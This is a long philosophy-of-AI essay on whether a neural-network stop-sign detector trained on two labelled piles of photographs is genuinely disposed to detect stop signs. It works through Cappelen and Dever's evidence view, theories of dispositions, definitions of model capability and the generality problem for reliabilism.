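# Does a Trained Classifier Detect Its Category, or Only Match It on the Training Data?

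## The stop sign detector and its two piles of photographs

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to a category, such as "dog", "tumour" or "stop sign". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, programs made of many simple units whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers supply examples instead of writing a definition of the category, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights until the program sorts the examples correctly.

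People who use a classifier mostly care about inputs it has not yet met, and they mean to include those inputs when they say that it detects or responds to stop signs. A standing tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions is a disposition. Glass is disposed to break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Whether a network that has sorted its examples correctly is disposed to respond to stop signs is harder to settle, because stop signs are never the only difference between one set of photographs and another. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024) raise this problem with an imagined network in *Making AI Intelligible*, which Oxford University Press first published in 2021. One part of the problem is what would make it true that the network is disposed to respond to stop signs, and the other is what would justify anyone in believing so.

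### How training works

The builders start by sorting photographs by hand into two piles. The positive pile holds the photographs that contain stop signs, and the negative pile holds the rest. Stop signs are the target category, the one the builders want the network to detect.

A photograph enters the network as a list of numbers. A colour picture 200 pixels wide and 200 high has 40,000 pixels with three brightness values each, which makes 120,000 numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and passes a single number to the next layer, which does the same. The last layer produces one number, *p*, between 0 and 1. If we connect a light that blinks whenever *p* exceeds one half, the network is a detector of something.

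Before training, the weights are random and so, for practical purposes, is the blinking. Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is. A common error score is −ln *p* for a positive photograph and −ln(1 − *p*) for a negative one, averaged over the piles. A positive photograph with *p* = 0.9 contributes about 0.11 to the sum, and one with *p* = 0.1 contributes about 2.30, so confident mistakes cost the most. The procedure then works out, for every weight, how fast the error would change if that weight grew slightly, and moves each weight a small distance the other way:

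new weight = old weight − η × (rate of change of the error with that weight)

Here η is a small number that the engineers choose. The procedure repeats this step, often many thousands of times, until the error is low. AlexNet, an early deep network that could tell a Shih Tzu from a Pomeranian, had over 60 million weights to adjust, according to the science magazine Nautilus.

Whether an answer is right depends in the end on what the humans who train the system take to be true, as Mścisławski (2022) remarks in *Is AI case that is explainable, intelligible or hopeless?*, a review of Cappelen and Dever's book. The error score is calculated only from the photographs in the piles, so two settings of the weights that produce the same outputs on those photographs get the same score, however much they differ on everything else.

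### Alfred and the blinking light

Cappelen and Dever's book is mainly about content, meaning what a state or signal is about and therefore what would make it correct or mistaken. Mahant, in a review also titled *Making AI Intelligible*, describes the book as starting from the observation that the outputs of neural networks seem to mean the same as the corresponding human words, and setting out to explain how they come to do so. In the opening example, an AI system turns down a person's application for credit. If the system outputs "high risk", what makes that output about risk, or about this person?

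Their second chapter presents a conversation between a philosopher and Alfred, an imagined AI specialist who thinks the whole inquiry is pointless. The stop sign detector (StopSignDetector in the book) suits a case like Alfred's well. When the network reaches a certain output state, a light blinks, and because a blinking light is not a sentence, people are seldom tempted to ask what it means. For Alfred, the output doesn't need a meaning as long as the tool is reliable, even if one could insist that the blink means "there is a stop sign here".

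The last chapter turns this attitude into a position, the "No-Content-Just-Evidence view", or the evidence view for short. It holds that a classifier's output is good evidence of its category but has no content. The rings in a tree trunk, for example, are good evidence of the tree's age, though they are not a message from anyone and cannot be mistaken about it. If the blinking light is like the rings, the builders don't need a theory of meaning.

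But then everything depends on reliability, meaning the share of correct outputs over a stated range of cases, including cases not yet encountered. Those new cases matter because a light that tracked stop signs only in photographs already sorted by hand would be useless. The same is true of the more serious uses in Alfred's dialogue, which by Mścisławski's account include loans, medical diagnosis and the identification of criminal suspects.

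### The argument in steps

Cappelen and Dever attack the evidence view at exactly this point. Their argument takes up only part of a few pages, and it is easier to assess with its steps pulled apart:

1. The trained network responds to some structural property of photographs. Call it S.
2. S separates the two piles: the photographs in the positive pile have it, and those in the negative pile lack it.
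3. For the network to be disposed to respond to stop signs, S must go with stop signs in new photographs too.
4. Many different properties separate the two piles, and many of them do not go with stop signs elsewhere.
5. The causal link that we know of runs from S to the output.
6. So the match between S and stop signs in the piles gives no reason to expect a match in new photographs.

If the last step stands, the evidence view loses the reliability it was counting on, or at least any right to count on it.

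How much the opening step establishes depends on the meaning of "structural property". On a thin reading, S is the property of having pixel values that push this network's output over one half. Every network trivially responds to a property like that, and if a network sorts the piles without error, the property separates them. On a richer reading, S is a feature that explains the response, such as a red octagon or a certain texture in the upper half of the picture. There may be a single such feature or a jumble of them, and inspecting the network's internal workings is the natural way to find out. The thin reading is enough for the argument, but it makes "S goes with stop signs in new photographs" mean only that the network sorts new photographs correctly. The argument then depends mainly on its later steps.

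Nobody would demand that S match stop signs in every possible photograph, but a match in five more from the same street would be too little. The third step therefore needs an account of what dispositions require and over what range of cases, as well as a decision about what the target category is. Mitchell, a computer scientist writing in *Science*, recalls a Twitter post by the driver of a Tesla that kept stopping abruptly at one spot for no apparent reason. A billboard beside the road showed a sheriff holding up a stop sign. One driver's post is only an anecdote, but it illustrates the difficulty of choosing the category. A network that responds to the billboard is arguably correct if its task is to find photographs that contain stop signs, but wrong if its task is to tell a car when to brake.

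The fourth step is the least disputable of the six, because more than one property can separate the piles. Red octagons do, but so might the word STOP, a metal pole at the edge of the frame, or the kind of street corner where towns put stop signs. Being one of the photographs in the positive pile also separates them, and no new photograph has that property. For twenty new photographs, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to assign "blink" or "dark". All of them are compatible with perfect sorting of the piles, but only one is right on all twenty.

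Cappelen and Dever also bring up, in a footnote, two networks trained on the same data. A toy case shows how such a pair can come apart. Suppose a network has only two inputs: the first is 1 if the photograph contains a large red patch and 0 if not, and the second is 1 if it contains an octagon and 0 if not. Every positive photograph has both and every negative photograph has neither, and the piles are the same size. The network multiplies the inputs by weights *a* and *b*, adds the products and subtracts a threshold *c*. The light blinks if the result is above zero. (The standard logistic function turns the result into *p* for the error score.)

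With this error score, each photograph changes a weight in proportion to the input that the weight multiplies. The two inputs are equal in every photograph in the piles, so *a* and *b* always change by the same amount, and training does not change the difference between them. A network that starts with *a* = 3, *b* = −1 and *c* = 0 eventually reaches *a* = 5 and *b* = 1, with *c* at about 2.6. One that starts with *a* = −1, *b* = 3 and *c* = 0 reaches *a* = 1 and *b* = 5, with the same *c*. Both sort the piles perfectly. For a photograph of a red lorry, however, the first network's result is 5 − 2.6 = 2.4, so the light blinks, while the second's is 1 − 2.6 = −1.6, so the light stays dark. For a stop sign that the sun has bleached white, the results are reversed.

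Real networks take in pixels rather than ready-made features, and they start from small random weights, so they will not behave this neatly. Experiments are needed to find out how far networks trained on the same photographs diverge, and on what sort of new photograph. Cappelen and Dever point to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered, often slightly, to change a classifier's answer.

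The argument does not yet establish the conclusion. The million ways to go wrong on twenty photographs don't make an error likely, because the number of possibilities doesn't determine their probability. If training tends to find properties that go with stop signs elsewhere, then success on the piles is a reason for confidence, even a strong reason. Builders also commonly keep back some labelled photographs from the same source, the held-out test set, and use them only to measure accuracy. Once the network has labelled a few thousand of these correctly, the million possibilities are much less worrying. Exactly what that success proves, and about which future photographs, is a mathematical question. The record of detectors in use also bears on whether success on labelled photographs carries over to new ones.

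The argument may also prove too much. A medical student who learns to recognise measles from textbook photographs also works from a finite pile, and any number of properties separate the measles pages from the rest. If the existence of so many separating properties were enough by itself to leave us no reason to expect success, we would have no reason to trust the student, or anyone else who generalises from examples. Cappelen and Dever need something that sets the network apart, and the fifth step, the causal one, might supply it. We know that the network produces its output by multiplying and adding, starting from pixel values. If that means stop signs play no part in producing the output, the match in the piles begins to look like a coincidence, and past coincidences are a poor reason to expect more. Much of the argument depends on whether the link from S really displaces a link from stop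 signs in this way, which is a question for causal reasoning.

### A disposition and a reason to believe in it

A reader could easily conclude from these steps either that the network is not disposed to respond to stop signs or that we have no reason to think it is. These conclusions are very different.

Whether an object has a disposition doesn't depend on whether anyone has good reason to think it does. A pane of ordinary glass is fragile even if nobody has ever struck it or visited the house it is in. Toughened glass can look just like ordinary glass, so a visitor may have every reason to believe that a pane of it would break under a light blow, and be wrong.

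The toy networks are in the same position. Suppose that where the detector will be used, octagons almost always go with stop signs and red patches do not. Then only the network that relies mainly on octagons is disposed to respond to stop signs there. A builder who has only the two piles has the same grounds for trusting each network. Those grounds may be poor, but the octagon network will still sort new photographs correctly, whether or not the builder is justified in trusting it.

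As it stands, the argument supports only the conclusion about reasons. Many properties separate the piles, but that does not show that the network responds to one of the wrong ones. To conclude that the network lacks the disposition, one would have to show that S is in fact sometimes present without a stop sign, or absent when there is one. Failures on ordinary new photographs of stop signs would be evidence of this. If other networks trained on the same piles turned out to respond to different properties, we would have less reason to trust this one, but that would not show that it lacks the disposition. One can read the causal step as a direct argument that the network lacks the disposition, because responding to S means not responding to stop signs, but that reading needs its own defence.

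The evidence view is vulnerable to both conclusions. Alfred required only that the tool be reliable, and a detector could be reliable by luck without anyone being able to know it. Tree rings, for example, were good evidence of a tree's age before anyone had worked out the connection. But someone deciding whether to rely on the light needs grounds for thinking it reliable, and the mere possibility of luck doesn't provide them. So even the more modest conclusion, if it is right, seriously weakens the view as a guide to using classifiers.

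### How much the argument is meant to show

Cappelen and Dever say there are "serious obstacles" to the evidence view, but that they have offered "in no way a conclusive argument" against it. (The book prints "No-Evidence view" in that sentence, but it must mean the No-Content-Just-Evidence view.) The discussion is one of four closing thoughts in the book, and elsewhere Cappelen and Dever assume that the outputs have content and ask how they get it.

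That may be why Mścisławski's chapter-by-chapter review of the book gives the passage only a few lines. He reports the point that a coincidental convergence is not enough to justify treating AI systems as reliable in new cases, and adds that this raises the question of what does justify trust in them, but he doesn't dispute any step. His complaint that Cappelen and Dever never say what they mean by "content" anywhere in the book is more useful here. The evidence view is defined by what it leaves out, so without an account of content it is hard to tell what Alfred gives up that the view's opponents keep.

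Those who believe the blink has content have no better guarantee that it is reliable. If the blink means "there is a stop sign here", that settles what would make a blink mistaken, but not how often blinks are mistaken. A believer in content who wants to know whether to trust the light in a new town has the same two piles of photographs to go on as Alfred, and the same large number of properties separate them. Content would add a standard of correctness, so a blink at a red lorry would be an error, whereas on the evidence view it is only poor evidence. Cappelen and Dever have their own theory of where such a standard could come from and whether the network's training history can supply it.

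## What it means to be disposed to respond to stop signs

Cappelen and Dever expect that any worked-out evidence view "will rely on a theory of what dispositions are". Their requirement that S go with stop signs in new photographs does not settle what it means for a thing to have a disposition while nobody is testing it. Philosophers have argued about this for most of a century, mainly using glasses and electrical wires as examples.

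On the simplest account, a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way if it met the stimulus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* (2006) calls this the simple conditional analysis and counts Ryle, Goodman and Quine among its supporters. On this analysis, the network is disposed to blink at stop signs if and only if its light would blink if someone showed it one.

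A network is disposed to respond to stop signs only if it would respond to a scene with a stop sign and would not respond to a similar scene without one. The first condition is not enough, because a light that is stuck on also meets it. The light would be on whatever the scene.

### Finks, masks and mimics

In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin published a counterexample to the simple analysis that had circulated informally among philosophers for years. He imagined an "electro-fink", a machine attached to a dead wire. The machine instantly makes the wire live whenever a conductor touches it, so the wire would conduct if touched even though it is now dead. The machine can also run in reverse, cutting off a live wire on contact so that it would not conduct. A disposition is finkish if testing for it would remove it, and the lack of a disposition is finkish if testing for the disposition would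 produce it.

A detector could be finkish too. Suppose its weights are random, but a server sends it trained weights whenever a photograph arrives. The detector would blink at a stop sign, even though the network now in the car is not disposed to. Now suppose the network is trained, but the server wipes its weights whenever a photograph arrives. This network is disposed to respond to stop signs, but it would fail every test.

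A fast enough server could wipe the network before it responds, even though the photograph has to arrive before the server reacts. The stimulus and the disposition are then both present for a moment, but this doesn't guarantee the response. Lewis (1997) argues in *Finkish Dispositions* that many dispositions take time to produce their response and can be interrupted partway. An ordinary circuit breaker, for example, cuts off a current that would otherwise electrocute someone. Because a network computes layer by layer, the server could wipe the last layers while the first are still running.

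Masks, which some philosophers call antidotes, leave the disposition alone and block the response. A fragile glass in good packing material would not break if struck, but it is still fragile. Johnston introduced cases of this kind in 1992. Bird's example is a poison, and *Teleological Dispositions* spells out the point: someone who has swallowed it could still take the antidote, so the poison is disposed to kill and yet need not kill. For the detector, imagine a power-saving circuit that keeps the light dark while the car is parked. A stop sign opposite the parking space produces no blink, although the weights are exactly what they were on the road. (Whether a deliberately misleading change to a photograph is also a mask is a harder question, and it needs the experiments on such changes.)

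A mimic is a case where the response occurs without the disposition. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a character called the Hater of Styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if struck, but few people would call it fragile. Similarly, if a clerk at a photograph archive puts a small white dot in the corner of every picture that contains a stop sign, a network that responds only to white dots will blink at every stop sign picture in the archive and stay dark at the rest. Both conditionals hold in the archive, but it still seems wrong to say that the network responds to stop signs.

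Some philosophers defend the simple analysis against all these cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Choi and Gundersen hold that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. Similarly, the archive network is disposed to blink at stop sign pictures inside the archive but not outside it. A builder might like this approach because it obliges everyone to state the conditions they have in mind. The drawback is that, on this view, wrapping a glass removes its disposition to break when struck.

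A related defence adds the words "under standard conditions". Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, gives the example of a sugar cube covered in cling film. It will not dissolve in water, but it would under standard conditions, which do not include cling film. The defence then depends on what makes conditions standard. If "standard" just means the conditions in which the thing performs, the analysis is empty, because any detector blinks at stop signs under the conditions in which it does so. A builder who explains away each failure as a non-standard case risks making this empty claim.

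### A causal basis inside the network

Lewis accepts that finks refute the simple analysis and tries to repair it. He imagines a sorcerer who is fond of a certain glass and has resolved to cast a protective spell the instant anything strikes it. The glass is a perfect duplicate of others from the same production line, which are fragile. Lewis assumes that dispositions are intrinsic, meaning that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. He concludes that this glass is fragile too, and that its protection comes from the sorcerer.

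Lewis's repair relies on a causal basis, a property of the thing that joins with the stimulus to cause the response. In glass, this might be a feature of its molecular structure. On his analysis, a thing is disposed to give a response if it now has some intrinsic property B such that, if the stimulus came and the thing kept B for long enough, the stimulus and B would together cause the response. B must also include every intrinsic property of the thing that helps cause the response.

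For the network, B is its architecture together with its weights. To determine whether the network whose weights the server would remove is disposed to respond, we suppose that a photograph arrives and the weights stay in place until the last layer has finished. The light would blink, so the network has the disposition. The detector with random weights shows why the cause has to be complete. Its architecture is already right and would help cause the blink once the trained weights arrived. But the architecture is only part of what the network would contribute, and the trained weights are missing, so the detector does not yet have the disposition.

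Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, grants that Lewis's repair deals with finks but finds that it fails for masks. The parked car supports this, since the weights don't change and the sign is in view, yet the light stays dark. Lewis thinks the problem is largely about how we describe such cases. We can include the absence of antidotes in the stimulus, or we can say that the disposition is present but masked, and he prefers the first. The Stanford entry points out that this is hard to reconcile with his sorcerer example. An unwrapped duplicate of the packed glass is disposed to break when struck, so if dispositions are intrinsic, the packed glass must be too.

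Lewis's treatment of mimics is more useful for the detector. The archive network passes his test as it stands, because its weights and the dotted picture together cause the blink. He would then ask whether the word for the disposition requires a particular kind of process. He suggests that "fragile" requires breaking by a certain direct and standard process, which the Hater's intervention is not. "Lethal" has no such requirement, since we call HIV a lethal virus even though it only weakens the body's defences and other infections do the killing.

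"Responds to stop signs" could work like "lethal", where the route to the effect is unimportant, or like "fragile", where the route matters. Alfred only wants the light to go with stop signs, so the first reading suits him. Someone who asks what the network is *really* detecting has something closer to the second in mind. The difference matters less than it may seem, because on either reading the network fails outside the archive, where no clerk adds the dots.

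The assumption that dispositions are intrinsic has a more serious consequence. Suppose we install one copy of the toy network that relies mainly on octagons in Ohio and another in Japan, where stop signs are red triangles pointing down. The copies are duplicates, so for Lewis they have the same dispositions. Each is intrinsically disposed to respond to octagons, and it is a fact about Ohio that octagons there are stop signs. Other philosophers allow extrinsic dispositions. Hundertmark, following McKitrick, gives the example of a knight who is not vulnerable, mainly because of his armour. If we allow these, the Ohio copy is disposed to respond to the local stop signs and the Japanese copy is not. Both descriptions predict the same blinks. On either one, we could know all the weights and still not know whether the network responds to stop signs, because we would also need to know what the local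 stop signs look like.

### A suitable proportion of conditions

Real detectors respond to some stop signs and miss others, which a single conditional describes poorly. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, list five problems for conditional analyses besides finks and masks. One is that dispositions come in degrees, since a glass can be more fragile than a mug, while a conditional is either true or false.

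Another problem is that of Achilles' heels, which Vetter sets out in detail in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*. A very sturdy concrete block has one weak spot, and if it falls on a particular corner at exactly the right angle and force, a chain reaction breaks it. The block is not fragile, even though one very precise conditional about breaking is true of it. A crystal glass that happens to survive one particular kind of fall is still fragile. Manley and Wasserman propose that a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if it would give that response in a suitable proportion of the specific ways the stimulus could occur. Context helps determine what proportion is suitable.

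Suppose we list 1,000 situations in which a stop sign could appear to the detector, each with its own light, distance, angle and weather. The table gives invented results for one network on two such lists. In every row, the network's success rate is the same for both lists, and only the mix of conditions differs.

| Viewing conditions | List A | Blinks | List B | Blinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 600 | 588 | 200 | 196 |
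| Rain or dusk | 200 | 150 | 300 | 225 |
| Night, in headlights | 120 | 54 | 300 | 135 |
| Sign partly covered | 80 | 16 | 200 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 808 | 1,000 | 596 |

With a threshold of 75%, the network is disposed to blink at stop signs on list A (80.8%) but not on list B (59.6%). With a threshold of 90%, it fails on both lists. If we count only stop signs in clear daylight, it passes at 98%. Two people may therefore agree about every blink of the same network but disagree about whether it is disposed to respond to stop signs, because they are considering different ranges of cases. Epistemologists face a similar choice when they ask over what range of cases a method must be reliable to produce knowledge.

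The score also depends on how we divide the conditions. If we split each of the 120 night conditions on list A into ten, one for each of ten kinds of street lamp, and the success rate at night stays the same, there are 2,080 conditions and 1,294 blinks. The score falls from 80.8% to about 62% without any change to the network or the roads. The Stanford entry raises a general version of this difficulty. There are infinitely many possible conditions, and it is very hard to say what a proportion of them would be, or how much weight each should have. For a detector, a natural solution is to weight conditions by how often cars will meet them. But then the disposition belongs to the network in a given place and period of use, and Lewis would object to that.

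Vetter finds a further problem about chance. Suppose random noise in the camera gives the detector a 1% chance of staying dark in every condition on the list. On the usual theory of conditionals, "it would blink" is true only if it blinks in *all* the nearest such situations, and because of the noise there is always one in which it doesn't. The score drops to 0 out of 1,000, which is absurd for a detector that works 99% of the time. Vetter's solution is to specify each case in full, including the noise, so that the light either blinks or stays dark in each. The proportion of cases in which it blinks is then about 99%. Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, calls a disposition "minkish" if the thing that has it might not show it when tested. Any detector with a noisy camera has such a disposition, and Hájek thinks minkish dispositions are entirely familiar.

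The proportion account also needs a second list, of scenes without stop signs, because the light that is stuck on would score 1,000 out of 1,000 on the first. And we can't tell from a score whether the 192 dark cases on list A are mistakes or show the limits of what the network responds to. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a similar difficulty for theories that explain meaning by dispositions.

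### A sign in the road and a picture of one

Cappelen and Dever introduce the detector as a device that processes images from a car's camera "to see if there is a stop sign ahead". In their closing argument, they ask whether it is disposed to react to pictures of stop signs, and then whether it is disposed to blink "when presented with a stop sign". These are different stimuli, because there can be a picture without a sign in the road, as with the sheriff's billboard, and a sign in the road may not produce a usable picture.

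The network alone takes in lists of numbers, so at most it can be disposed to respond to pictures. Only the larger system of lens, camera and network can respond to a sign on the road, and the 1,000 viewing conditions applied to that system. Suppose mud covers the lens. The network keeps its disposition, since no picture of a stop sign has reached it. One person may say that the whole system also keeps its disposition but the mud masks it, while another may say that a system with a muddy lens no longer has it.

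The distinction affects what a test can establish. Testing a classifier on labelled photographs shows how it responds to pictures, and generally to pictures that somebody chose to keep. To draw conclusions about how it responds to signs in the road, we need a further premise about how the car's camera turns signs into pictures.

### Responding to S and to stop signs at once

A network that detects the structural property S may also detect stop signs, because a thing can have many dispositions at once, and several of them can have the same basis. Cappelen and Dever suggest otherwise when they say that the network is "really detecting" S, which they add may be too complicated for any human mind to grasp. Lewis even allows a thing to have opposite dispositions. A finkishly fragile glass may have one property that disposes it to break if struck, and another that would remove the first and so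 disposes it not to break.

A mercury thermometer is a more ordinary example. When the mercury gets warmer, it expands, and the top of the column rises. The column responds to the expansion and, through it, to temperature. Expansion is the immediate cause of the reading, but it would be odd to say that the thermometer detects only expansion.

On the proportion account, we can score the network on both dispositions. If we read S thinly, as whatever pushes this network's output over one half, the light blinks in all of any 1,000 conditions that have S. With stop signs on list A, it blinks in 808 of 1,000. If the threshold is 75%, the network has both dispositions. S gets the higher score, but on the thin reading S would get a perfect score for any network, including one that never missed a stop sign. So the higher score is no reason to deny that the network responds to stop signs.

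The comparison has a weak point, because a law of nature ties the expansion of mercury to its temperature, while stop signs may have no comparable tie to S. If S is an octagonal outline, the shape of the sign produces it in the picture, but if S is a white dot, the connection is a clerk's habit and doesn't hold outside the archive. The network always responds to S, but whether it also responds to stop signs depends on how S and stop signs are connected. Cappelen and Dever's claim that the link from S overrides any other is a claim about causes.

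### What it is for a model to have a capability

People who build and test AI systems seldom speak of dispositions. They ask what a model is *capable* of. To answer that, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin adapt the traditional conditional analysis of human ability, on which a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. Since a model may not try to do anything in the ordinary sense, they replace trying with a condition about how the model's output is best explained. On their account, a model can do a task if, in some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds whenever that output is best explained as directed at the task.

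The reference to explanation is meant to exclude coincidence. They imagine a man called Kevin who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without error. He may have memorised these particular vases, or he may be sorting them by condition and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. In either case, his record doesn't show that he can detect forgeries. Similarly, if someone tells a language model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the correct answer is no evidence that it can add.

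Harding and Sharadin's practical test for the explanation is whether the output changes when we change something relevant to the task and stays the same when we change something irrelevant. For the stop sign detector, we could edit the sign out of a photograph and see whether the light goes off, then put the sign back and see whether the light stays on when we alter the sky, the pole and the parked cars. The archive network fails because removing the dot turns the light off and removing the sign does not. In the full procedure, an evaluator discards the outputs that fail the test and calculates the success rate on the rest. If only 20 photographs out of 1,000 remain, a perfect score on those 20 is weak evidence, and they warn against relying on such a narrow set.

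The analysis was designed for language models, which can attempt a task and get it wrong in countless ways. A detector has only two outputs. If removing the stop sign changes the output and nothing else does, the detector's light is either always right or always wrong. So for a simple classifier, the success rate adds little to the test of explanation.

The analysis therefore depends on what "best explained" means, and property S is a problem here too. Harding and Sharadin judge explanations largely by how well they predict what the model would do in altered circumstances. By that standard, the thin version of S is always a better explanation than stop signs, because it predicts every blink. The analysis can count a network as a stop sign detector only if a good explanation must do more than predict, for instance if we must also be able to state it without running the network. Harding and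 Sharadin concede that no amount of behavioural evidence fully settles which explanation is best, and that evaluators may have to look inside the model.

They also distinguish a general ability from one tied to a particular use. An auctioneer who handles only vases that Kevin has seen before could sensibly employ him, although he cannot detect forgeries in general. The archive network is in the same position as long as it is used only on the archive.

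Technical work on capabilities tends to be closer to the proportion account. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) models how the features of each test item interact with a system's capabilities to produce its performance. The paper infers capability profiles for 68 entrants in a competition for artificial agents and for 30 agents built for tests of object permanence, the understanding that hidden things still exist. A capability profile for the detector would record how it copes with darkness, rain and obstruction. This profile would be the same for lists A and B, whereas a single percentage differs between them.

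*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over "slices", groups of test items that share similar conditions. Under this definition, a single failure is only an observation, because an ambiguous question or a random slip could have caused it. The rows of the table are slices, so the detector's 45% at night would be a more useful finding than its 80.8% overall. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) says a model has the capability to solve a problem if its probability of success is above a chosen threshold, which is meant to separate stable capability from lucky guesses. A high probability rules out luck but not memorisation. Also, a classifier with fixed weights gives the same answer to the same photograph every time, so its probability of success on any one photograph is either 0 or 1.

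*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) studies something like masks in models that handle both images and text. It measures performance on a task without help, with the correct answers to the preliminary steps supplied, and with false answers supplied. Suppose a system has to find a sign before it can classify it. If it does badly alone but well once someone has marked where the sign is, it could already classify the sign but had trouble finding it.

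## Over what range of cases a detector must be reliable

Alfred, the imagined AI specialist, asks only that the detector be reliable. Cappelen and Dever think anyone who agrees with him needs a worked-out theory of evidence and reliability. The best-known candidate is process reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. On this theory, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman counts perception, memory and good reasoning as reliable processes, and guesswork, wishful thinking and hasty generalisation as unreliable ones.

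The theory applies well to Alfred. The belief belongs to the driver, who sees the light blink and concludes that there is a stop sign ahead. All that matters is how often beliefs formed this way are true, so the blink doesn't need to mean anything, and the driver doesn't need to know how the network works.

But that number depends on which scenes are counted as well as on the network, so the driver's process has no definite reliability until someone specifies the scenes. Suppose the light blinks at 808 of every 1,000 stop signs and at one in every 100 scenes without a sign. On a route with 1,000 signs and 10,000 other scenes, it blinks correctly 808 times and falsely 100 times, so a driver who believes there is a sign whenever the light blinks is right 89% of the time. On a route with the same signs and 100,000 other scenes, there are 1,000 false blinks, and the driver is right only 45% of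 the time.

### The generality problem

It is also unclear what the process is. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) imagine that Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree, and believes that there is a maple nearby. The sequence of events from light entering her eyes to her forming the belief happens once and produces one belief, so it can't have a tendency to produce true beliefs. Only a repeatable type of process can have such a tendency, and this sequence belongs to countless types, including vision, judging trees by the shape of their leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (here, a transparent window). These types differ widely in reliability.

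The driver's belief has the same problem. It comes from trusting dashboard lights, from trusting this network, from trusting this network at dusk, and from trusting it at dusk when something partly covers the sign. Each description is accurate, and each describes a process with its own success rate. Larger AI systems can be described in even more ways. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) lists training stages, document retrieval, tools, prompts and institutional uses that a description of a language model's process could include.

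Conee and Feldman set three conditions on a solution. It must follow a principle rather than pick types case by case, it must give plausible verdicts about which beliefs are justified, and it must keep to the idea that a process's reliability justifies the beliefs it produces. They compare saying that "the relevant type" of process decides the matter, without saying what makes a type relevant, to saying that the suitable type of horse wins races. Ordinary categories are too broad to help much. For example, a quick glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about how many leaves it has. They conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak".

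Even if everyone agreed on the type, they could still disagree about the time period. Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, points out that Goldman first allowed "reliable" to refer either to how often a process succeeds in the long run or to how often it would succeed in cases that may never occur. On the long-run reading, we must decide which years to count. Storm forecasting has improved with better instruments, and it may get worse if the climate becomes more erratic. If a country redesigns its stop signs in 2030, a detector that works now may have a poor lifetime record, and it would be odd if that made a driver unjustified in trusting it today.

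Philosophers who apply reliabilism to software tend to define reliability over possible cases. *Beyond transparency* (2025) borrows William Alston's definition of a reliable instrument as one that would usually succeed "over an appropriate range of cases". *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) calls reliability dispositional and bases the range on the kinds of cases in which people use the system for a given task. This view is close to the proportion account of dispositions, and Alston's word "appropriate" is as unspecific as "suitable" is in that account.

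### Fake barns

Goldman also described a famous case, in 1976, in which the surroundings seem to matter more than the observer. A man with excellent eyesight drives through an area full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to look at one of the few real barns and correctly believes that it is a barn. Still, most people who hear the story are reluctant to say that he knows it is a barn, because he would have believed the same of any of the façades.

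Robert Brandom's reading of the case draws attention to the boundaries of the area. Suppose the façades are common in the driver's county but rare in the rest of the state, and common again in the rest of the country. With some invented numbers, and a driver who believes "barn" of everything that looks like one:

| Area | Real barns | Façades | Share of "barn" beliefs that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
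| County | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| State, including the county | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Country, including the state | 100,000 | 400,000 | 20% |

A driver looking at one barn is unreliable relative to the county, reliable relative to the state and unreliable relative to the country. Brandom holds that nothing about the driver or the barn makes one of these areas the right one. A reference class is the group of cases over which we calculate a frequency, and a single event belongs to many such classes. Frise notes that the generality problem and the problem about time both appear to be versions of the problem of choosing a reference class.

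Each row of the table is still a fact, and someone buying a detector can often choose a row without settling any philosophical question. A bus company that runs only in the county needs the figure for the county. If the county is full of billboards showing stop signs, the detector is a bad purchase, however well it does elsewhere. Choosing a row is harder in the theory of justification, where the question is whether this driver's belief about this sign is justified, and the answer can't depend on which area we happen to be considering.

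### Buijsman's local range

Buijsman, in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, uses classifiers to argue that reliability should be measured over a small range of cases. He thinks the usual assumption is that every case of a process in the actual world counts. By that standard almost no classifier is reliable. Most possible grids of pixel values are meaningless static, and a program that has to choose between "dog" and "hammer" will get them wrong. Buijsman also cites a test with realistic pictures, in which a vision model misclassified 97% of the possible poses of some familiar vehicles, including a motor scooter on its back wheel that it labelled a parachute. Classifiers can also fail when the world changes after training, as programs that forecast product demand did at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

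The static affects the stop sign detector differently. A photograph 200 pixels square consists of 120,000 numbers, each with 256 possible brightness levels, so the number of possible inputs has nearly 289,000 digits. Hardly any of these inputs show a stop sign, so a light that never came on would be right about nearly all of them. "All possible inputs" is therefore a useless range for judging this detector.

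Buijsman's next premise is that people get justified beliefs from classifiers, since many classifiers perform very well on the inputs they receive. If so, the relevant reliability must be local. Reliabilists who already trust some classifiers will probably accept the premise. Cappelen and Dever need not, because they use their stop sign argument to question whether past success gives us any right to trust the next output. Buijsman's argument is about where to measure reliability if classifiers can justify beliefs, and he assumes that they can.

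Buijsman argues that most existing solutions to the generality problem don't let us describe the process more narrowly, as "believing this classifier about ordinary photographs in daylight". Under these solutions, processes are sorted by the believer's evidence, by the words people ordinarily use for ways of forming beliefs, or by the steps of the believer's thinking. A user who sees only the output has the same evidence and takes the same steps whether the photograph is easy or hard, so all these cases belong to one broad type.

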